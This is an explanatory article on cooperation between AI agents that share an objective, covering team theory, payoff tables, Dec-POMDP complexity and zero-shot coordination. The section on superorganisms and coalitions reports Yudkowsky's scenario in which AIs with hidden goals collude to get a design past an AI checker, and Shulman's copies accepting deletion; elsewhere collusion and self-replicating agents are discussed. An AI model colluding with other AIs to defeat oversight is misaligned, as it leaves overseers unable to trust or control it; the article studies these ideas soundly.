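# Cooperation between artificial agents that share an objective, and among self-replicating systems

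## What it means for agents to share an objective

In game theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include people, firms, trading programs and the language models that now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents can help one another, ignore one another or fight over resources, and we might expect those with the same objective to help. Copies of one program seem to be the clearest case, since they presumably all have the same objective. Biologists face a related puzzle with genes, which copy themselves and often work together although they have no objectives.

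Two copies of one program, running on two machines and each instructed to "maximise the score", may or may not share an objective, depending on how their points are counted. If a single counter records the points of both copies, they are a team, and a point is worth the same whichever copy earns it. If each copy has its own counter, neither gains from the other's points, and the two are rivals if the points come from one limited supply.

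*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation built around this difference. Five language-model agents spend energy on all the text they generate, earn it back by answering exam questions, and stop running when they reach zero. Agents can revive one another by donating spare energy. In the competitive version, each agent's goal is to "maximize your own energy". In the cooperative version, it is to maximise "the TOTAL energy of ALL agents combined". Little else differs between the two. The competitive agents all read the same sentence, but each pursues a different quantity, its own energy, whereas the cooperative agents all pursue the same total.

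### Code, instructions and payoffs

A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome meets an agent's own goal. Two agents can have the same code, instructions or payoffs, but having one of these in common does not guarantee the others.

Agents that share code, instructions or payoffs need not share all three. Agents with the same code can have conflicting payoffs. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that different people may each run a copy of the same software to act on their behalf. If one copy bargains for a landlord and the other for the tenant, a higher rent is better for one and worse for the other. Agents can also have the same instructions but different code, as in the Energy Society, whose five agents run on five different language models. Payoffs can be the same even when nothing else is. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima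 are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) mention assistance games, which model a person and a robot. The robot's payoff is by definition exactly the person's, even if the robot still has to learn what the person wants. Copies of one model can also have different instructions but the same payoff. For example, an engineer might have one copy write software and another look for faults in it, and judge both by whether the product works.

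It is hard even to know what a language model's payoff is. Developers train models partly by reward, but *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that this reward is a signal for adjusting the model's parameters during training, not a payoff in the situations where the model later acts. For example, a model playing the role of a fisherman has no fish of its own to lose. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, note that economists pay human subjects in money but cannot pay a model that way, and that it is unclear what models "want". Their partial remedy is a scenario in which every running instance has its own credit balance and shuts down if the balance drops below zero. Experimenters can stipulate in the prompt that credits matter, but whether a model acts as if they do depends on the model.

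### Impartial and self-regarding goals

The goal "maximise the score" doesn't specify whose score. An impartial goal, such as "as few people as possible catch measles", is about the state of the world and stays the same whichever agent holds it. A self-regarding goal, such as "my process keeps running", is about the agent's own task, reward or survival. Two copies of an agent with the measles goal rank all outcomes the same way, but if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, they will disagree as soon as there is room for only one.

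Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, illustrates the point with two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country right or wrong". Their creeds are worded identically but differ once "my country" is replaced with the country's name. Armstrong applies the same test to imaginary copies of one agent. Copies devoted to a single cause agree with one another, as do copies that add up everybody's wellbeing. Selfish copies disagree, even though each would state its preference as "everything to me!"

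An impartial goal need not be kind. One of Armstrong's examples of a single cause is increasing the number of paperclips. A self-regarding goal need not be selfish in the everyday sense, either. "Finish the task I was given" sounds dutiful, but it sets two copies at odds if they have separate tasks and share one computer. Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. Derek Parfit introduced these terms in 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* gives the example of parents. If each parent must care for their own family, they all follow the same rule but have different aims.

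It is usually clear what "my" refers to when a person says it, but not when an AI system does. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) relays a list of six coherent ways to frame an AI self: as the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), a single running instance, a collective of instances, a lineage of models, a character, or a whole system with its tools and surroundings. The choice affects cooperation between copies. If "I" means the weights, "my survival" refers to the same thing for every copy, so a goal that looked self-regarding is one they all share, whereas if "I" means the instance, each copy has a separate goal. Even when two systems have the same functional self, *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) allows that they may be separate candidates for welfare, so what is good for one need not be good for the other.

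### Payoff tables and equilibrium

Game theorists represent such situations as tables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants, Luigi's or Fabio's. Neither cares which restaurant they go to as long as they meet.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
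| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A picks a row and B picks a column. The first number in the cell where they cross is A's payoff and the second is B's.

Suppose A and B both go to Luigi's. If A alone switched to Fabio's, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0, and the same is true for B. Their choices therefore form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Both going to Fabio's is another. The definition covers only changes by one player at a time, not how the players reach an equilibrium or whether it is a good one.

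The two numbers in each cell of the dinner example's payoff table are equal, so this is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same payoff in any given outcome. This is the exact meaning of "sharing an objective". Emmons and colleagues trace the study of these games to team theory, the branch of economics that Jacob Marschak began in the 1950s and later developed with Roy Radner.

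The dinner is also a coordination problem, a situation in which agents want compatible choices but must work out which ones. David Lewis made the idea central to his 1969 account of convention, building on work by the economist Thomas Schelling. Coordination problems and common-payoff games overlap without coinciding. If Fabio's closed down, the diners would still have a common payoff and would no longer have a problem. Conversely, two people whose phone call drops have a coordination problem with unequal payoffs. In the version of this case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the one who calls back bears the cost and gets 1, the one who waits gets 2, and if both call or both wait they get nothing. (Compatible choices here are different choices, which is awkward for two agents that always think alike.)

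In a social dilemma the trouble is temptation. Each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, which Conitzer and Oesterheld give with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating. With more players, this becomes the tragedy of the commons, which *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes as self-interested users depleting a shared resource.

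*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) states the conditions for a two-player dilemma. Each player's payoff is R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating against a defector. A dilemma requires R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, along with at least one of T > R (greed) and P > S (fear). In the table above, R is 3, P is 1, T is 4 and S is 0, so greed and fear are both present.

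When fear is the only reason not to cooperate, the result is a milder game, the stag hunt. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 2 each, a hunter who settles for a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. The game meets the conditions, but a hunter who trusts the other to turn up gains nothing by switching to hares. It is probably better seen as a coordination problem in which the good outcome is risky to pursue, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) likewise describes it as "coordination-flavored".

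The prisoner's dilemma depends on each player caring only about its own payoff. If both players instead have the impartial goal of raising the total, each player's payoff for any outcome becomes the sum of the two original payoffs, which is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. This is a common-payoff game, and cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does. The change of wording in the Energy Society is meant to have this effect. Two copies of an agent may therefore not be in a prisoner's dilemma at all, which has to be settled before asking whether they would cooperate in one.

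Groups of agents can fail because the agents don't coordinate or because some defect for their own gain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats miscoordination and conflict as separate failure modes and adds a third, collusion. Collusion is roughly cooperation against the interests or rules of the people the agents are supposed to serve, though its definition is disputed.

### Replicators and selection

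The discussion so far assumes agents that weigh one outcome against another, which genes do not do. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" to discuss genes along with other things that multiply. In 1982 he defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). For questions about cooperation, it is more useful to define a replicator narrowly, as anything that causes copies of itself to be made. A chain letter with instructions to send it on fits this definition more clearly than a tax form in a photocopier. Every replicator needs something else in order to be copied; for example, a gene needs the machinery of a cell, and a computer virus needs a host computer.

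Copying is rarely perfect, and an imperfect copy may differ from its original in ways that affect how often it gets copied. For example, a short program that writes copies of itself into free memory might occasionally get a character wrong. Most errors would break the copy, but an occasional one would make it faster, and the faster version would eventually fill most of the memory. This is selection, in which some variants become common because they leave more copies than others. Dawkins named three properties that matter for a replicator: how long it lasts as a type, how many copies it leaves, and how faithful those copies are. Philosophers of biology dispute whether evolution by natural selection requires replicators, and some think a looser kind of reproduction is enough.

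The program in this example has no goal of filling the memory. People often describe replicators as if they wanted to spread, which is harmless shorthand unless the replicator is also an agent. A language-model agent that could start further instances of itself would be both a replicator and an agent. It might have any goal, but selection would favour whatever behaviour led to more instances, and that behaviour could conflict with the goal.

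### Four views

Some argue that a shared objective makes cooperation stable, because no agent can gain by departing from the best joint plan when all receive the same payoff. Others answer that a shared objective is not enough, because agents with identical payoffs can still choose clashing plans or act on different information, and agents whose payoffs are only similar can end up far from cooperation. An argument from decision theory holds that similar agents cooperate even when their interests conflict, since an agent facing its own copy can expect the copy to choose as it does. A view from biology holds that selection preserves cooperation only where it leads to more copies of whatever produces it, a condition that Hamilton's rule makes precise for relatives.

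These four views address different questions, and some of them can be true together, but they disagree about particular cases. When two copies of a program with self-regarding goals play the prisoner's dilemma, the shared-objective view gives no reason to expect cooperation, because the copies do not share an objective. The ordinary analysis predicts that each copy will score 1, while the argument from similarity predicts 3 each. On the selection view, what matters is how points turn into further copies and whether cooperators tend to meet other cooperators. In the dinner game, the disagreement is about how both copies came to be at Luigi's, which is not explained by the fact that neither has a reason to leave once both are there.

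For AI systems, much depends on whether copies of a model share one goal or each have their own, and on whether they can settle on a plan that nobody arranged. It also matters whether they are subject to anything that could be called selection, which is an open question. When copies do cooperate, their reason for doing so affects whether they will continue. Perrault and Wilder note that an agent that helps a copy out of concern for the group should keep helping when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, whereas an agent that helps because their goals coincide should stop once those goals diverge.

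## The view that a shared objective makes cooperation stable

In a common-payoff game, every agent receives the same payoff, so none can gain at the others' expense. People who expect copies of an AI system to work together reliably mostly base that expectation on this fact. Economists worked out its consequences long before such copies existed.

### Team theory

In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), Marschak wanted a scientific account of how organisations work. The whole task was too big, so he started with a simple form of organisation, which he called a team. *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), which he later wrote with Radner, defines a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) quotes this alongside a looser definition by Bengt Holmström, for whom a team is roughly any group whose productive inputs are related.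 Engineers who call several AI agents working on one job a "team" usually mean something closer to Holmström's definition, which doesn't require the agents to share an objective.

Members of a Marschak–Radner team share an objective, but they control different variables and may act on different information (Radner 2018). A warehouse manager may know the stock, for example, while a sales manager knows the orders. Team theory covers who should decide what, who should know what, and what each member should do with what it knows. It doesn't cover how to keep members honest because, as Groves wrote in a 1973 paper on incentives, in the standard team problem "there is no incentive problem since there is no conflict of interest".

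An example from *Incentive-based Decentralization* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1987) shows how much trouble a shared objective saves. A firm on a river discharges waste that does a downstream firm between 1 and 2 units of damage. Treating the waste would halve the damage, at a cost that only the upstream firm knows. If the two firms were a team and could not communicate, the upstream firm would treat the waste whenever treatment cost less than 0.75, the average benefit. With separate profits, it would never treat the waste unless paid to, and if the payment depended on how much damage the downstream firm reported, that firm would have a reason to misreport.

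Pratt and Zeckhauser design payments that get the two firms to behave as a team would. In some cases no payments can do this, for example when only the polluter knows how harmful its emissions are on a given day. A polluter on the same team as its neighbour would act on what it knew. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore say that team members have an "automatic incentive to co-operate".

The proof that a team's best plan is stable takes three lines:

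1. Let *u* be the payoff that all the agents receive, and let *s* be the joint plan that makes *u* as high as possible.
2. If one agent alone departs from *s*, the result is some other joint plan, so *u* is no higher than before.
3. Since *u* is also the departing agent's own payoff, that agent gains nothing, and *s* is a Nash equilibrium.

Emmons and colleagues credit this result to Marschak and Radner's book and rightly call it obvious. The proof also covers agents that know different things, because the plan can include rules such as "if you see a fire, call the others".

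The three-line proof assumes a plan whose payoff is "as high as possible", but somebody has to find that plan. Ten agents with three options each have 59,049 joint plans, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Developers of learning systems therefore search locally, making small adjustments that raise the payoff and stopping when no small adjustment helps. The resulting plan is a local optimum, and a better one may exist. The proof doesn't apply to a local optimum, because an agent might still gain by making one large change.

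### Agents that run the same strategy

Emmons and colleagues closed much of this gap for agents that all run the same strategy, where a strategy assigns a probability to each available action. They proved that if swapping the agents leaves the payoffs unchanged, and no small change made by all of them together would raise the expected payoff, then no single agent can gain from any change to its own strategy, small or large.

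The proof is by contradiction. Assume that no small change made by both agents together would raise the expected payoff, but that one agent could raise it by switching alone to some new action. Now suppose both agents independently take the new action with a probability of 1 in 100. Exactly one of them will take it 1.98% of the time, and both will take it 0.01% of the time. The team gains when exactly one does. The result may be terrible when both do, but this is 198 times rarer, and a smaller probability would make it relatively rarer still. With a small enough probability, the expected payoff therefore goes up, which contradicts the assumption that no small joint change would raise it.

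Agents with shared weights are a natural case. Developers who train a group of agents for a common task often let each agent gather its own experience, then pool the resulting updates into a single set of weights that all the agents run. This training searches only among strategies that the agents have in common. The agents can still behave differently, because a strategy can depend on what an agent observes. They can even have different bodies and starting points, provided that whoever chooses the strategy doesn't yet know which agent will get which. Emmons and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it.

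If training has reached a local optimum, retraining only one copy cannot improve the team's result; a developer would have to change at least two. The theorem also extends to competition between teams. If each of two rival taxi companies has a shared strategy that is a local optimum against the other's, no single taxi can do better for its company by departing from that strategy. If each agent's payoff differs from the common one by at most a small amount, no agent can gain more than twice that amount by deviating, although nearly shared goals cause other problems.

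It is less clear how much of this applies to today's language models. The guarantee comes from training on the common payoff, and Emmons and colleagues concede that in practice it may not be possible to check how close training has come to a local optimum. Shared weights alone are not enough for the guarantee to hold. If a developer trains a model to answer one user at a time and then sets fifty copies to work on a joint project, the copies share weights that nobody has optimised for that project.

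### Two taxis and ten robots

Emmons and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of people needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. The payoff is the number of groups that get their ride, so each cell needs only one number:

| | Mobile drives home | Mobile drives to work |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto drives home** | 1 | 2 |
| **Auto drives to work** | 2 | 1 |

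The taxis should split the trips, but if they are identical and cannot communicate, they have no way to decide which taxi goes where. Any fixed rule sends both home or both to work, for a payoff of 1. If each taxi tosses a fair coin instead, they split the trips half the time, for a payoff of 2, which raises the average payoff to 1.5. This is the best strategy they can share, because if each drives to work with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half.

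Having both taxis toss a coin is also a Nash equilibrium, as the theorem requires. If Auto tosses a coin, Mobile's choice makes no difference, since either trip has an even chance of duplicating Auto's. The taxis fall half a point short on average because nothing distinguishes one from the other.

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose each group is so large that it needs both taxis. Matching trips then have a payoff of 1 and different trips a payoff of 0, as for the two diners choosing between Luigi's and Fabio's. Tossing coins is again a Nash equilibrium, with an average payoff of 0.5, but it is now the worst strategy the taxis could share. If each chose work with probability 0.6, the average would rise to 0.52. Training would lead away from the coin toss and towards a fixed choice.

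A Nash equilibrium rules out gains from one agent changing its strategy, but several agents might change at once, and in different ways. In the original taxi game, suppose that Auto starts driving to work 60% of the time, perhaps because of a fault. Mobile's choice now matters, because its average payoff is 1.6 for driving home and only 1.4 for driving to work. If Mobile adapts, Auto has a reason to drive to work even more often, and their strategies diverge until Auto always drives to work and Mobile always drives home. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in certain degenerate games, a local optimum among shared strategies is stable against small, differing changes by several agents if and only if it involves no randomising.

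To measure how common the unstable cases are, they also generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, and ran two learning methods ten times on each game to look for the best shared strategy. In games with random payoffs, the best strategy they found was randomised, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the game's size. This never happened in games where the highest payoffs always went to agents that all chose the same action.

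The taxis' incentives remain aligned despite this instability. Mobile adapts to Auto's bias because this is better for both taxis, and if the process runs smoothly, they end up with 2 instead of 1.5. But if an operator noticed that the taxis were duplicating trips and sent both the same correction, they would duplicate trips again. Emmons and colleagues warn that such instability could cause major coordination failures if nobody manages it.

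Sometimes the agents do best by all taking the same action instead of dividing the work. In another of the paper's examples, ten robots each choose between actions *a*, *b* and *c*. If all ten choose *a*, the payoff is 1. If exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, it is very slightly more than 1. Anything else pays 0. Robots with a common strategy could try for the higher payoff by each choosing *b* one time in ten and *c* otherwise, but exactly one robot would choose *b* only about 39% of the time, so they would usually get nothing. The best shared strategy is for all of them to choose *a*. Because it involves no randomising, it is stable even if several robots make small, differing changes. That stability also means they would not drift to the slightly better plan in which one chooses *b* and nine choose *c*.

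Agents with private information can also do worse when they must use identical strategies. Emmons and colleagues describe two robots on a team that reach a resource only one can use. Each robot's need is equally likely to be high, making the resource worth 6, or low, making it worth 4, and only that robot knows which. Each can act cautiously or aggressively. If both are cautious, one gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource, and if both are, they destroy it. The best shared strategy is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive one time in six when need is high, which yields about 5.04 on average. (The paper gives 4.28, apparently an arithmetic slip, since two robots that are always cautious already average 5.) If only the first robot is ever aggressive, and only when its need is high, the average is 5.25. The robots share an objective in both cases,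 so the loss comes only from having to use the same strategy.

### Superorganisms, copy clans and coalitions

The best-known applications of this reasoning to AI predate the language models to which people now apply it. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) is about emulations, hypothetical programs that mimic a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Anyone with the hardware could copy them like other software. Shulman expected some to form superorganisms, "groups of emulations ready to self-sacrifice in service of the superorganism".

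Shulman mostly had routine sacrifice in mind. An employer could save the state of an emulation when it was rested and at its most productive, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. He thought this might multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than an hour. A copy that cared about its own survival would rather escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion because another copy would carry on with whatever it cared about.

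In his account, deletion also supports cooperation by limiting how far copies' values diverge. All copies of one saved state start with the same motives, and its owner could test that state exhaustively before copying it, in staged situations and by inspecting the software. But copies have different experiences, and their values might drift apart, so members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted after a limited time, "to preempt any such value divergence". An organisation could staff itself with any number of copies whose motives it knew, and they would solve collective action problems "even in the absence of overarching legal constraints".

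One such problem is piracy. A lineage that found a way to make its members more productive would earn the most by limiting their number, because unlimited copying would drive wages down to the cost of running the hardware. Ordinary software sellers need courts to prevent such copying, but copies with shared, stable values could refrain from making too many of themselves. Shulman thought that even rival superorganisms could enforce treaties with inspection teams drawn from both sides. If the inspectors regularly reverted to an earlier saved state, neither side would need to fear that they would remember its secrets and use them in an attack.

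Shulman offered several different reasons why a copy might accept deletion. Some people think that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and they might regard being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others want to go on living but care about something else more. A soldier who would die for her country once might, he suggested, do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her commitments. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to promote solidarity among them. If A is going to split into B and C, and cares about both equally, A will want B and C to care about each other.

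Shulman called his paper a very brief sketch, and it depends on a technology that does not exist. It also claims that superorganisms would outcompete emulations that look after themselves, which needs an argument about selection as well as one about payoffs. In a talk at Oxford in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he made a similar case for intelligent software in general, comparing software superorganisms to social insects. The shared objective in the paper takes a lot of maintenance. The copies cooperate reliably because somebody tests them at the start and keeps replacing them before they can change.

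The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he lists goal coordination among the advantages digital minds would have over biological ones. Large human organisations are inefficient partly because their members never have quite the same purposes. Bostrom argues that a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this problem. Such a clan is a team in Marschak's sense, whose members have the same interests because they are copies.

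Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, has made a bolder claim about systems that start out with different goals. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he expected that in a world with twenty superintelligences and humanity, the superintelligences would cooperate with one another and not with humans. "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent," he wrote. He was arguing against the proposal to keep AI systems in check by having them police each other. In his example, an AI with the hidden goal of filling the universe with staples submits a design for nanotechnology, which is checked by an AI with the hidden goal of making paperclips. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its design through, and the checker verifies the commitment and approves the design.

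Neither AI cares about the other's goal, so the three-line proof does not apply to them with their current goals. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the ideal version of the bargain that Yudkowsky expects. The AIs read each other's code, negotiate terms that reflect how much of the future each could expect to control, and adopt a shared utility function (a single measure of how good outcomes are) that embodies the deal. If they adopted it, they would be playing a common-payoff game and have no reason to defect.

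The difficulty is in getting both AIs to adopt the shared goal. Until they have, each would do best by appearing to adopt it while keeping its old goal, so the agreement depends on whether the other can tell. Yudkowsky therefore limits the claim to cases where the checker can verify the designer's commitment, which he says rules out human-level intelligences. He also gives a version without such commitments, in which the designer hides in its design the code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between the two. This too requires a superhuman checker. The argument is therefore much more speculative than the one about copies, and Eric Drexler, who has written at length on how people could use many AI systems safely, rejects its conclusion.

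### The premise of a shared, impartial goal

Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, describes the common objective as a simplifying assumption of team theory. Economists who study incentives drop this assumption, which gives them most of their interesting problems. The proof of stability depends almost entirely on it. If each agent has its own payoff, the third line of the proof fails, because a change that lowers the group's total can still raise the payoff of the agent that makes it.

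Copying a program does not guarantee that the assumption holds, because copies with an impartial goal want the same thing but copies with a self-regarding goal may not. Shulman's soldier cooperates with her copies because they all value the same country. An emulation that values its own survival can cooperate in the same way only if it counts the other copies as itself. The proof cannot establish which of these cases the copies of an actual AI model resemble, because that depends on the model.

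## The view that a shared objective is not enough

If two agents have exactly the same payoff, neither would gain by abandoning the best joint plan once both are following it. But they first have to pick the same plan, and each has to expect the other to pick it, perhaps without their ever having met. They may also see different parts of the situation while they carry it out. A common payoff solves none of these problems, and if the payoffs differ even slightly, an agent may also gain by defecting.

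### Choosing the better plan

Schelling described a very simple game that the economist Michael Bacharach later named Hi-Lo. Two players choose High or Low without communicating:

| | B chooses High | B chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In experiments almost everyone chooses High, and it is hard to imagine a good reason for choosing Low. Yet choosing High does not follow from standard game theory, because both players choosing High and both choosing Low are Nash equilibria. In either case, a player that switches alone gets nothing. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) describes the difficulty as a vicious circle, in which each player has a reason to choose High only if it expects the other to.

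The obvious ways to justify choosing High fail. A might assume that B is equally likely to choose either option, since A knows nothing about B. High would then be worth 1 on average and Low 0.5. But B can reason the same way, so A would know that B was certain to choose High, which contradicts A's starting assumption. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed adding a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. This gives the right answer but doesn't explain why it is right, and Harsanyi later abandoned the principle.

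Better alignment between the agents can't fix Hi-Lo either. Making them care more about each other would replace each player's payoff with a weighted average of the two. Their payoffs are already equal in every cell, so the table would stay the same.

Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a different solution, team reasoning, which keeps the players' preferences the same but treats the team as the one choosing. A team reasoner works out which combination of choices is best for the team and then does its own part, whereas an ordinary player decides what to do based on what the other will probably do. In Hi-Lo the best combination is High and High, so two players that each know the other is a team reasoner both choose High.

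Bacharach and Sugden disagreed about when people reason as a team. Bacharach thought it depends on how a player happens to frame the problem, and that a team reasoner does what is best for the team even if it does worse itself. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, cooperating with a player that is sure to defect raises the pair's total from 2 to 4, so a team reasoner that cares about the total cooperates and gets nothing. Sugden's team reasoners want some assurance that the other will cooperate, and they reject a plan that leaves one of them worse off than it could have been alone. In Sugden's later work, even both players choosing Low can count as a solution to Hi-Lo, because each does better than it could guarantee alone.

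Neither theory shows that a player *ought* to think of itself as part of a team. Gold and Colman doubt that any argument from instrumental rationality could show this, because such arguments start from an agent that already has goals, and the question is which agent that should be. A developer could presumably avoid the question by building team reasoning into both agents, but the coordination would then come from the developer's choice and not from the payoff alone.

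Agents that learn by trial and error face a more practical version of the same problem. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each receive 2 if both choose *a*, 6 if both choose *b*, and −10 if they choose differently. Suppose each starts by choosing *a* 90% of the time. The first agent to adjust can expect 0.8 from *a* and −8.4 from *b*, so it settles on *a*. The second then does the same, and they are stuck with 2. If they had started by choosing *a* only 10% of the time, they would have reached 6. Sinha and colleagues propose making the agents over-optimistic early in training, so that the rare payoff of 6 counts for more than its probability warrants.

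If the agents can talk, one message is enough in Hi-Lo, because neither player has any reason to mislead the other. But Robert Aumann showed that talk can be useless in a version of the stag hunt. Two stag hunters get 9 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both hunt hares. Each hunter wants the other to hunt the stag, even if it plans to hunt hares itself, so a promise to hunt the stag conveys nothing about the speaker's intentions.

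When several plans are equally good, as for the two taxis that must serve different groups, even team reasoning cannot select one. Repetition can help. Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller (1990) studied players with identical interests who repeat a coordination game and have no shared way to tell their options apart. Such players can choose at random until they coordinate, then treat that outcome as a precedent. Two taxis that toss coins each morning until they split the trips, and then keep their routes, fail to split the trips on one morning on average. Over 100 mornings they would average about 1.99, compared with 1.5 if they tossed coins every day. Players can also learn from a failed attempt. If two diners choosing among three restaurants miss each other on the first night, only one restaurant remains that neither has tried, so they can meet there the next night.

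However, agents can interpret even a shared precedent in different ways. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes two agents that twice choose between a pair of levers and want to match each time. If they match in the first round, they will match again if both repeat their choice or both switch, but not if one repeats and the other switches. Repeating seems more natural to people, but the payoffs do not favour it.

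### Divided information

Agents that agree on a plan may still have to act on different evidence. Researchers usually model this situation as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which consists of:

- a set of states that the world can be in, and a set of actions for each agent;
- the probability that any combination of actions will move the world from one state to another;
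- the observations that each agent may receive, with their probabilities;
- a single reward for the whole team at each step, and a number of steps.

Each agent has a policy, which assigns an action to every sequence of observations it might have made. The problem is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, an agent that makes five decisions must plan for 31 sequences, and so has about 2.1 billion possible policies. Two such agents have more than four billion billion pairs of policies.

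A single agent with a partial view has as many policies to choose from as two agents do, but it can simplify its planning by summarizing everything it has observed as one set of probabilities about the state of the world. Two agents with separate evidence have no common set of probabilities, so what each should do depends on what the other may have seen and how the other will act on it.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000; journal version 2002, online edition 2013) shows how much harder planning becomes when control is split among agents that share an objective. For a single agent that sees the whole state, the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For a single agent with a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods can take exponential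 time. With two or more agents it is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be guessed and then checked in exponential time. No polynomial-time method can solve every such problem, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into a team problem. The puzzle is to cover a huge square grid with tiles so that all neighbouring tiles are compatible. In the team problem, two squares are picked at random, each agent learns the position of only one, and each names a tile for its square. The team pays a penalty if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling. Since neither agent knows which square the other has, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same complete and correct tiling. A grid with 1,024 squares on each side has over a million squares, but 40 coin tosses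 are enough to pick two of them, so a team problem that lasts only about 40 steps can contain a puzzle of that size.

Teams with divided information can still work well. The theorem is about finding optimal policies in the hardest cases. Guaranteeing a nearly optimal solution is just as hard in the worst case, but researchers often find one. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, computed policies that came within 1% of a proven upper limit on a standard box-pushing problem of up to 100 steps. The method of Sinha and colleagues runs in polynomial time and comes close to the best known results on several benchmarks, although it guarantees only a local optimum. Some kinds of problem are also much easier than the general case. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes whose complexity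 ranges from NEXP to polynomial time, depending for example on whether the agents' actions and observations affect one another.

If the agents could share everything they saw instantly and without effort, they would amount to one agent with several bodies, and the added difficulty would disappear. But messages take time, and two robots pushing a box have to stop pushing, or at least divert some effort, to communicate. Goldman and Zilberstein found that communication can improve a team's performance but does not change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problems they studied.

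The theorem is about a planner that writes every agent's policy in advance, so the difficulty would remain even if the agents were perfectly obedient. It therefore has no bearing on whether the agents are willing to cooperate.

### Partners that trained apart

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns against treating a common-payoff game as though a single planner always chose for all the agents. That simplification gives the right value for the best plan. But a single planner can break ties arbitrarily, so the simplification leaves out the question of which of several best plans each agent will select.

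This question becomes pressing when different developers build the agents. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) posed the problem of zero-shot coordination, in which agents train separately and then have to work together on the first attempt. They may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on what to do in any particular game. Self-driving cars from different manufacturers face roughly this problem when they meet on a narrow road.

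The usual way to train a team is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Hu and colleagues show what can go wrong using a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they both get its value only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and always scores 1 with its own copies. An agent trained the same way elsewhere will probably have settled on a different one. If each picks one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They should both pull the tenth lever and score 0.9, but it is the only lever that self-play would never choose.

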